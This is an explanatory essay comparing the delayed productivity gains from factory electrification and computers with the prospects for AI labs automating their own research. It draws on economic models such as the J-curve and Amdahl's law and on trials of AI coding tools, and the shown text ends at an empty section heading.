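# Will complementary investments slow the automation of AI research?

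## What delayed the gains from electricity and computers

AI companies ("labs") such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their models to help with the research that leads to the next ones. If models take over more of that work, AI progress could speed up a great deal. But the gains from electricity and computers were slow to arrive. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, yet manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. American businesses bought computers in large numbers during the 1970s and 1980s, while productivity growth fell. In both cases, firms had to make many other changes before the new machines raised productivity, and those changes took a long time. It is still unclear whether labs will face a similar delay when they automate their own research.

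Economists call these further changes complementary investments. They are the money and time a firm spends on the things a new technology needs before it pays off, such as redesigned workflows, tools, training and data. Much of this spending creates intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets that are not physical, such as software, skills, routines and the way a company divides up its work. Complementary investment matters most for a general-purpose technology, which is one that firms use across many activities, keeps improving, and prompts its users to make further inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that economists' lists of such technologies have grown too long for the concept to mean much, but they count both electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies.

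Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when a firm produces more with the same workers and equipment.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known account of the delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), which compared the computers of 1990 with the dynamos, or electric generators, of 1900. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors made up under 5 percent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Their share passed 50 percent around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to rise rapidly only in the years that followed.

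The way factories worked before electricity delayed its gains. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical plant of the 1880s, where one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

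Owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed little else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

During the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each department had its own motor and its own short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A department could run late while the rest of the plant stood idle, and firms typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so even a large saving on fuel barely reduced the total cost.

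Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, looked more expensive than group drive. Each motor had to meet the peak load of its own machine, so a plant could need five to seven times as much motor capacity. But engineers could put machines wherever they liked. They could lay out a plant in the order of the work, run cranes through the space that belts had filled, and move one machine without stopping the others. Buildings could be lighter, since the roof no longer had to carry the shafts, and they could spread out over a single storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineer at Columbia University, collected reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have put in electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

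So engineers knew about the gains about twenty years before they were visible in national figures. The table shows the spread of motors alongside two measures of manufacturing productivity. Its figures come from Devine, except for the share of motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity, which is calculated from the horsepower counts in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

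| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Motor capacity running on purchased electricity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

The last column is the odd one because it shows American manufacturers getting less and less output from each unit of capital for forty years, a trend that reversed only after 1919. David's 1990 paper offers part of an explanation. Firms that added motors to an old plant usually left the shafts and engines in place, so they had two power systems and used neither fully. Electrification at this stage could therefore lower measured productivity.

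David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had a decade of extraordinary growth. This breadth suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

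### Computers and the productivity paradox

The slogan for the computer version of the puzzle comes from *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a book review by the MIT economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing a book about American industry that presented automated manufacturing as a revolution without showing that it had affected productivity, and he thought the problem was general. The slowdown in productivity growth was severe. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) estimates that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

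Some of the gains may have gone unmeasured. When an airline opens a reservation desk that answers the telephone all night, its customers are better off, but measured output stays the same. Much of the spending also went unmeasured. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price, counting support, training and the hours staff spent learning new software. He also finds a counterpart to group drive in the offices of the 1980s, where many companies used new personal computers as terminals for the old mainframe and did not reorganize work.

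Economists learned more about what caused the delay from data on individual firms than from national totals. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) compared growth in computer use with growth in productivity at 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994, measuring both over periods of different lengths. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment would, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to complementary investments that firms made slowly after buying the computers.

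This evidence is good but not conclusive. Firms chose how many computers to buy, and the better-run ones may have bought more. Errors in measuring a firm's stock of computers also tend to distort one-year changes more than long ones, which alone would produce some of the same pattern.

In a 1998 paper summarized in AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms that combined computers with decentralized work practices were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old way of working could end up worse off than if they had done nothing. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) explain that work practices come in clusters that fit together, so adding a new machine to an old cluster can disrupt arrangements that used to work. They estimate that the capital associated with computers,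 including intangible capital, may be five or more times what the official accounts record. Later economists modeled this as the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls while firms build intangible capital and rises once they use it.

### Why the changes took so long

Old equipment was often still worth using. A steam-powered mill with years of life left cost its owner little extra to keep, whereas a proper electric plant meant paying for a new building as well as motors. David and Wright blame most of the slow adoption before the 1920s on this. Devine found that electric utilities had far more success selling to firms that were putting up new buildings than to firms that already had power plants. One Maine shoe factory kept turning its line shafts with electric motors until 1962. Owners who waited for their old plants to wear out may have been making the most profitable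 choice.

Know-how for designing the new factories was also scarce. David (1990) stresses that factory architects and electrical engineers learned on the job, site by site. Their experience could grow only as fast as firms built new plants. The factory-building trade was fragmented, its skilled people moved around, and a company that developed a better design could not stop competitors from copying it, which weakened the incentive to develop one. Utilities provided some of the missing expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

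Even experts had to proceed by trial and error. Engineers argued about group drive and unit drive for a quarter of a century, and as late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric held that one could hardly say which was better without knowing all the conditions in a given plant. Machine tools also needed redesigning, because toolmakers had built their lathes and drills for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products for unit drive, and one engineer was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools around motors. That redesign was still only a trend in 1928, according to a textbook from that year. David adds in his 2000 paper that firms in such a period spend a good deal on approaches that turn out to be dead ends.

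Workers can delay the gains from new technology without resisting it. In the clearest case in this literature, a large maker of medical products, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt call "MacroMed", bought computer-controlled equipment so that it could make a wider variety of goods. It made many other changes at the same time, such as abolishing piece rates and letting workers schedule the machines themselves. The results fell well short of management's hopes. Workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine to change products, because stopping made them less productive, and they carried the rule over in good faith. The new machines were flexible enough to be run this way, and half-finished goods piled up. MacroMed eventually started again at a new site with hand-picked young employees who had little experience of the old methods. Productivity there rose so much that management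 had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

Finally, factory owners depended on toolmakers to offer machines that suited motors and on utilities to offer cheap, reliable power. In 1909, nearly two-thirds of motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Factories shifted toward utility power after about 1914, when steam turbines and larger networks lowered its price. David and Wright point out that utilities also had to escape regulation by town governments before they could build regional networks.

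Some of these causes delayed the whole economy more than they delayed individual firms, which matters for a question about a few AI labs. The forty years from the first power stations to the productivity surge is a figure for a whole economy, and much of that time passed before the average firm had reason to rebuild. Firms that did rebuild seem to have waited much less. The manufacturers in Crocker's survey had their extra output by 1901. The pattern seems similar for computers. The medical supplier Baxter spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, plus about $3 million a year to run it, and saved $10 million to $15 million a year, so it recovered its money within a few years. For a single organization that wants to change, the five to seven years in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2003 study is probably a better guide than forty.

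### Doubts about the electrification story

In his 1990 paper, David compared industries and found that growth in secondary electric motors, which drive machines on the factory floor, could account statistically for about half of the 1920s acceleration in productivity growth of roughly five percentage points. The rest had other sources, such as continuous-process production and shift work.

In later work with Gavin Wright, he argues that a purely technological explanation is inadequate. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year had been arriving in the United States. The war stopped the flow, and Congress then severely restricted immigration by law. After 1920, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than it had been a decade before. Employers became choosier, workers changed jobs less often, and factories had a strong reason to get more from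 each hour of labour. These changes in the labour market were largely independent of electricity, but they happened to coincide with its spread, and David and Wright think the combination made the 1920s extraordinary.

British factories also electrified, but their productivity growth increased much less than that of American factories. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that schooling was one reason for the gap. American high schools were producing workers who could follow written instructions and switch between routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. If they are right, the size of the gains from electrification depended on complements that no manufacturer could have built alone.

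Jack Triplett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, objected to the comparison itself, because computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the timing of one could reveal little about the other. In 2000, David pointed out that the price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The estimate he used for computing services was a fall of 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93. Triplett considered estimates of that kind too low, and David replied that faster chips had not made office work proportionally faster, because software had grown to use the extra power. Neither argument was decisive, but David claimed only that prices gave no grounds for rejecting the comparison, and that seems right.

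Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, also reviews the explanation that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to have much effect on national figures. David's figures partly support this. He estimates that computers supplied about half a percent of the services that businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979 and 18 percent in 1992, so when Solow wrote, the United States was roughly as computerized as its factories had been electrified in 1900. But the complementary-investment explanation remains credible because the gains within firms that already had computers kept growing for five years or more, which a small national share cannot explain.

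David was also careful about forecasts. He found that factory-floor motors and computers spread at almost exactly the same rate in their early years, a little over 26 percent a year, but warned that such matches are usually coincidences. He thought the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge was bound to come or when it would.

### Adjustment lags and input bottlenecks

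So far, "delay" has covered two situations that lead to different forecasts. An adjustment lag is a delay that ends once a firm has made the complementary investments. An input bottleneck is a limit set by a scarce input, and it lasts as long as the scarcity does, however well the firm has reorganized.

A simple formula helps. Suppose that a firm's output *Y* is the smaller of two quantities:

*Y* = min(*a* × *L*, *b* × *C*)

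Here *L* is the firm's labour, and *a* is how much each unit of labour could produce given the technology and how well the firm has organized itself around it. *C* is the supply of the scarce input, and *b* is the output that each unit of that input allows. When *a* × *L* is smaller, the firm can raise output by reorganizing, and it will grow unusually fast while it catches up. When *b* × *C* is smaller, raising *a* doesn't increase output, which grows only as the supply of the input grows or as the firm learns to get more from each unit. These limits are less strict for real firms, which can usually substitute some of one input for another. Even so, a firm that gets through an adjustment lag may then be held back by a bottleneck that the lag had hidden.

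Factory electrification faced both an adjustment lag, because of old plants and missing know-how, and an input bottleneck, because power was expensive. If power had been the only obstacle, firms that got it cheaply should have moved to the best arrangement early. Manufacturers near Niagara Falls had cheap hydroelectric power from 1895, but those that Devine describes, such as a large nut and bolt factory in North Tonawanda, built their plants around group drive. Cheap power led them to electrify sooner, but it did not give them the know-how to build the factories of the 1920s.

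In Britain, by contrast, factories adjusted fairly quickly once the electricity supply improved. The supply was split among small companies until Parliament set up a central board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this quick catch-up to Britain being a follower, which let it adopt a technology that others had already developed without repeating their mistakes.

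The same delay can be a bottleneck for one firm and an adjustment lag for another, depending on whether the firm can end it through its own efforts. Power was scarce in 1905 partly because utilities had not yet built their networks or settled their disputes with town governments, so manufacturers faced a bottleneck that was, for the utilities, an adjustment lag.

### The stages of AI research

Research at an AI lab runs in a loop, and different things can delay it at different points. It starts with choosing a question, such as whether a change to the training method would give the same capability for less computation, or why a model fails at some kind of task. Researchers nearly always have more ideas than they can test, so a good deal depends on judging which ones are worth trying.

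Next, someone writes the code, which can be a few lines or a substantial change to the lab's training software. This step often includes preparing data and building tests of whether the idea worked. The researchers then run experiments, usually by training small models with and without the change on a cluster of specialized chips. One run may take hours or weeks, and a single comparison may need many runs at several model sizes.

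The results are hard to interpret. A model with the change may score better because the idea is sound, because of chance, because of a bug, or because the researchers happened to tune its settings more carefully than those of the comparison model. If the result holds up under checking, the lab tries the change on larger models, where improvements that looked solid on small ones sometimes disappear. Eventually it decides whether to risk including the change in the very expensive training of a model meant for release. The researchers use what they learn along the way to choose what to test next.

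An AI model that writes code well immediately speeds up one part of this loop, much as a motor in the basement of the Taftville mill replaced the old power source. How much faster the whole loop runs depends on the other parts and why they are slow. Suppose researchers spend half the week waiting for experiments to finish. If the lab still allocates chips by rules from when people wrote code slowly and submitted few jobs, better rules would shorten the queue, and the delay is an adjustment lag. If the chips are already running day and night on experiments worth doing, the delay is an input bottleneck that reorganizing the lab would not remove.

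## The case that AI labs will face the same delays

People who expect a delay at AI labs can grant that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster) write most of a lab's code and write it well. They argue that labs built everything around the agents for people. A lab's training software has quirks that only long-serving staff understand. Its rules for allocating chips and its review habits date from a time when a researcher produced a few changes a week. Much of what the staff know about which results to trust isn't written down.

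To get the full benefit, a lab would have to change most of this. It would need places where agents can run experiments without damaging anything, tests that catch mistakes before a person reviews the work, written records of what senior staff know, and a policy on which jobs an agent may launch without asking. The people best able to build these things are the lab's own researchers, so the lab would lose some of their research time before it saw the gains.

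The argument so far is that labs will face an adjustment lag. Many of the same writers also argue that some tasks will stay with humans however well a lab reorganizes. If they are right, human attention is also an input bottleneck.

### The productivity J-curve

The standard model of the lag comes from *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). In the model, a firm uses the same workers and equipment to make both goods to sell, which statisticians count, and intangible capital, such as new routines and trained staff, which they mostly miss. When a general-purpose technology arrives, the firm shifts workers toward making intangible capital. Measured output falls or stalls while hours and equipment stay the same, so measured productivity drops even though the firm is as productive as before.

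Later the error runs the other way. The firm now has a stock of intangible capital that helps it make more goods. Statisticians count the extra goods but not the capital behind them, so productivity seems to grow faster than it does. In simplified form:

true growth − measured growth ≈ (*a* × growth of intangible investment) − (*b* × growth of the intangible stock)

Here *a* is intangible investment as a share of the firm's output, and *b* is the share of its income that intangible capital earns. Early on, investment grows fast and the stock of intangible capital is too small to earn much, so official figures understate productivity growth. Once investment levels off and the stock is large, the figures overstate it. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

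Nobody can observe most of this capital directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from share prices. If investors value firms with many computers at far more than the computers cost, the excess is probably the value of whatever those firms have built around the computers. In slides on the method, Syverson (2022) cites an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. The calculation uses $10 instead, with $5, $3 and $2 as checks.

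After adjusting for intangibles related to hardware and software, the three economists estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Syverson puts the gap for hardware alone at 3.7 percent in 2016, built up over almost 50 years, so software seems to account for most of the total gap. He also finds that the effect of hardware had already reversed, causing official figures to overstate growth.

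The estimate could be wrong because it infers complementary investment from share prices, which also reflect market power and investors' moods. It also measures how much American firms invested over decades, not how long any one firm had to wait.

The wait for results could be short. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of research a quarter. It moves 20 of them to building tools for agents for two quarters, so output falls to 80 units a quarter and the lab loses 40 units in total. When the tools are ready, all 100 researchers return to research and produce 150 units a quarter. The extra 50 units a quarter make up the loss in 0.8 of a quarter, or about ten weeks. An outsider who looked only at research results would have seen lower output for half a year, even though building the tools was a good use of the lab's time.

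With these numbers, the J-curve is a rather weak reason to expect slow progress. The delay would be long only if the tools took years to build, the gain were much smaller, or the tools didn't last. The last possibility deserves the most attention, because AI changes much faster than electric motors did. A factory laid out for unit drive in 1910 still suited the motors of 1925. But a lab whose agents lose track of long jobs might spend months on software that breaks research into small steps, and then release a model that can handle long jobs without that software.

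The table extends the example to the case where 20 of the lab's researchers must rebuild its tools for every new model. It shows average output per quarter, where 100 is the output before the lab had any agents.

| Time between new models | No working tools during the rebuild | Same, but half the old tools carry over | Old model and tools stay in use during the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 80 | 115 | 120 |
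| 3 quarters | 103 | 127 | 130 |
| 4 quarters | 115 | 133 | 135 |
| 8 quarters | 133 | 141 | 143 |

The top left figure most strongly supports the pessimists. A lab that gets a new model every two quarters, and can salvage nothing, finishes each set of tools just as it becomes useless and never leaves the dip. This happens only if the lab stops using its old model the day the new one arrives, which it has no reason to do. If it keeps the old model and its tools running, constant rebuilding permanently occupies a fifth of the staff, but the other 80 researchers still produce 1.5 units each, so output never falls below 120. The lab would presumably rebuild only if it expected the new model to raise output above 150.

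### Why speeding up part of the work gains so little

The J-curve is about when the gains arrive. Their size depends on how much of the work agents speed up, and the usual way to calculate it is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

*S* is the speed-up of the whole process, *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that 60 percent of the time on a lab's project goes to work that agents can do 10 times faster. That work then takes 6 percent of the original time and the rest still takes 40 percent, so the project takes 46 percent of its original time and *S* is about 2.2. Even if agents were infinitely fast, *S* would be only 2.5.

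Faster agents can also create work, because their extra output may need review. If that review adds 15 percent of the project's original time, the project takes 61 percent of its original time and *S* falls to about 1.6. In this example, the extra review adds two and a half times as much time as making the agents even faster could ever save.

Review may grow along with output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang 2026) models a project as a long string of small decisions. In the model, people have to specify the decisions that an agent can't guess, check its output, correct its errors and divide up the work, and each task takes effort in proportion to the project's size. In one set of simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a project twice as big still needed about twice the effort. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step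 right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

Liang acknowledges that most of this follows directly from the assumptions. Liang also lists developments that would make those assumptions false, including two that a lab can pursue: tests or proofs that make checking nearly effortless, and agents that learn while they work.

Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, but a lab can raise it through complementary investment. If better tools and routines let agents speed up 90 percent of the work instead of 60, *S* rises from 2.2 to 5.3 without any improvement in the agents. A low *S* today may therefore reflect either a lag or a permanent limit, and *S* alone doesn't show which.

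A plain reading of Amdahl's law also leaves out a firm's ability to move money between tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research organization with a fixed budget and a parameter that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At one value of the parameter, the model combines tasks in the same way as Amdahl's law. Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. On the plain reading, research goes 1.5 times faster. In Jones's model, at that parameter value, it goes 2.25 times faster, because the organization can move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5.

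That second factor depends on being able to hire more people at the going wage. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for a typical laboratory but less reasonable for a frontier AI lab looking for the few people who know how to run its largest experiments.

In the same model, the speedup depends mostly on how many human tasks machines can take over. If perfect machines take over a quarter of them, research goes at most 4 times faster. If they take over 90 percent, it goes at most 225 times faster. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put the typical field close to Amdahl's case, which is some evidence for strong bottlenecks in research generally. But he names software design and pure mathematics as areas where a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, since nearly all the work is thinking. AI research falls between those areas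 and a subject like particle physics, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and money.

The same idea leads to more pessimistic conclusions when applied to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that each is essential and a shortage of one limits the total. Total output therefore stays finite even if output is unlimited at 95 percent of tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown essentially not at all since then, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving. In their simulation of the future, AI speeds up growth for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be without AI, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly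 because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

In this model, a firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes exactly as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing on the day of the switch. It gains afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. This applies to single organizations too. In the historical data, the difference in improvement was at least 5 percentage points a year, so the gains came slowly. Agents improve much faster than that. If the mechanism works the same way in a lab, the gains should follow the switch fairly quickly, and a forecast of 4 percent by 2040 is a poor guide to what happens inside the lab.

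*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) addresses research more directly. It divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get overall productivity. AI has helped most with design so far. In drug discovery, it screens billions of candidate molecules, and the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials that take ten years or more. Oettl concludes that complementary investments determine the gains from AI. He thinks most companies are still adding AI to existing workflows, as factory owners once attached motors to their line shafts.

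His formula implies less of a bottleneck than he concludes. It multiplies the productivities of the stages, so making one stage ten times more productive makes the whole process ten times more productive, regardless of the others. A stage stops the process only if its productivity is close to zero. A bottleneck like the one in Amdahl's law requires the stages to combine in a way that gives more weight to the slowest, as they do in Jones's model.

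Two of Oettl's other points favour the labs. He says that software looks different from drugs and chips because its testing is also digital, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without any physical step. In a related model, he finds that better AI most helps organizations where a large share of workers are expert in using it. His evidence for this is thin, since it mainly shows that academic subfields with more AI experts added experts faster after Google released the language model BERT in 2018. But if expertise is the scarce complement, AI labs have an advantage because they have more of it than anyone else.

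### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean the word as a slight. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

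In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its effects into stages, using language models as his example. Researchers first develop methods and capabilities, such as the models themselves. Companies then turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt the products early, perhaps to make simple apps, and much later people and institutions adapt to what has become possible. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

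Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in their newsletter in May 2026 as one about the labour market. Before a capability has an economic impact, someone has to build products, change how organizations work, and deal with regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan exempted criminals, who can use AI to do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt it, so slow adoption offers no protection against them.

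It takes further argument to show that these steps apply to a lab's own research. Regulation of hospitals or banks doesn't slow an experiment inside Anthropic. A lab has to build tools for its researchers, but it doesn't have to package them for outsiders or persuade anyone to buy them. Changing how the organization works applies most clearly to labs, but it is also the step they can do the most to speed up.

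In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) split the economy into a sector that makes AI and a sector that uses it. In their model, only the users need to build up organizational capital before AI pays off. Among producers, each improvement in AI makes the next one cheaper to develop. They don't test their assumptions about producers, so the model is hardly evidence that labs avoid the lag. But anyone who applies the J-curve to labs is extending it further than they do.

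Narayanan has since argued directly that AI labs will face the same delays. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research and development it had automated, at several levels of autonomy. Some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Narayanan replied that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different achievements, and that none guarantees the next.

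He gives three reasons. One is the precedent of software engineering, which he thinks we should expect AI research to follow by default. In 2025 many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. By his account, many companies have since basically reached that point, but they still employ engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. The companies are also finding problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout.

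Another reason to expect delays is that some essential work is hard to formalize as a task. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify, leaving humans to work entirely in the gaps between tasks. He therefore expects humans to remain a bottleneck even when AI does 100 percent of the tasks, with no sudden jump at that point. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control of it.

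The claim is hard to test, since the work in the gaps is by definition work that nobody has written down. By Amdahl's law, if this work takes up 5 percent of a lab's time and agents do everything else almost instantly, research could still go up to 20 times faster, which most people would call a sudden jump. Narayanan's argument therefore requires that work in the gaps take up a large share of the lab's time, or that it grow as the tasks around it speed up. It may well grow, for the same reason that review does, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

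The last reason is what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse because everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Oettl reports a consistent finding from Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers and received 4.8 times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. The individual gains are probably overstated, since scientists who adopt AI early may have been more productive to begin with. The 4.6 percent contraction also seems small compared with those gains.

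Part of the paradox depends on progress being visible only in hindsight. This is less of a problem for AI labs than for most sciences, because labs can often measure whether a change to training achieves the same capability with less computation. It remains a problem for research into entirely new methods, where similar models producing similar ideas could do the most damage.

Narayanan's own group has tested agents on open-ended research and found them lacking in creativity and judgement. He discounts this because better models may soon fix it, so his case doesn't depend on agents staying weak. However, it does combine two explanations, a temporary lag and a lasting bottleneck. If software companies are still learning how to use AI, the big gains are on their way, but not if humans are a lasting limit.

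### What happened at software firms

The best early experiment on AI and software development found that AI slowed developers down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for a randomized trial in early 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. Tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected to be 24 percent faster, and even afterwards they believed they had been about 20 percent faster.

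The result is out of date for current models, since today's agents can finish jobs in a single run that the models tested couldn't have attempted. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is a more durable finding, and it is a reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speed-up, at labs as much as anywhere else.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, but in February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design. AI had become so useful that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to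 $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

The raw figures are weak evidence, but they suggested a speed-up of about 18 percent for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

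Trials like these measure one person doing one task. A company also has to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and release it without breaking anything. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about this every year. In its 2024 report, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in how much software teams delivered and a 7.2 percent fall in how stable it was. In the 2025 report, which drew on nearly 5,000 respondents, AI adoption was associated with more software delivered, but still with lower stability. DORA concluded that AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses, so teams with good testing and quick feedback benefit, while disorganized teams get more disorganized.

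Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed records of work instead of opinions in its 2025 report on more than 10,000 developers across 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Review time per pull request rose by 91 percent. Faros found no significant link between AI adoption and performance at the company level.

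These findings closely resemble the review term in the Amdahl example, where faster writing sends more work to reviewers who read no faster. But neither dataset comes from an experiment. Teams choose how much AI to use, and a team under pressure to ship might both adopt more AI and write worse code. Pull requests are also a poor measure of output, since a developer can split the same work into more of them.

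The whole sequence could be read as a J-curve, with a dip in 2024 and a recovery in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) takes roughly this view. It places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the curve because companies have adopted the tools but not yet the habits of precise specification and checking that the tools require. It also cites US Census Bureau data on early industrial uses of AI, where most firms improved after a short disruption.

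The models improved enormously over the same two years, so delivery could have recovered because companies reorganized or because the AI got better, and surveys of this kind can't separate the two. A dip alone shows very little, since a tool that doesn't help would produce one too. The best evidence for the J-curve would come from comparing two companies with the same models and finding that the one that had invested more in its workflows pulled ahead over several years, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers. DORA's finding about well-organized teams is partial evidence of this kind, though those teams may just be better at everything.

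### How far software firms resemble AI labs

Much of the work at a lab is software engineering on large codebases that many people change at once, and Anthropic has run into its own bottleneck in code review. METR's first trial may resemble a lab more than an ordinary company in one respect. Its developers were experts working on mature projects they knew very well, as senior researchers do with a lab's training software, and an outside helper has the most to learn on such projects before it is useful. But the developers used general tools that nobody had adapted to their projects, and labs are well placed to adapt theirs.

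The biggest difference between software companies and AI labs is what they use code for. A software company has to find out what customers want, and doubling the number of features may not make them happier. This partly explains the disappointment Narayanan describes, where companies ship faster and users hardly notice. A lab uses much of its code to run its own experiments. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, the researchers can get their answer almost a week sooner, if they have the chips to run it.

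But experiments bring difficulties that most software doesn't have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the research engineering tests on which agents score well leave out two obstacles: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. A software team usually finds out within minutes whether a program runs. In a pilot study mentioned in the same report, forecasters put the chance that AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two at only 18 percent, even supposing that it outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

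Compared with the software precedent, labs will probably have less trouble turning code into something useful and more trouble knowing whether a result is right. If labs follow the same course, they should report large increases in code and experiments well before their models start to improve faster. If progress later accelerated by more than better models could explain, that would support the J-curve. If the gap between output and model improvement lasted for years at labs that had already rebuilt their tools and routines, the lasting human bottleneck that Narayanan expects and a shortage of chips would become better explanations.

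## The case that AI research is unusually free of such delays

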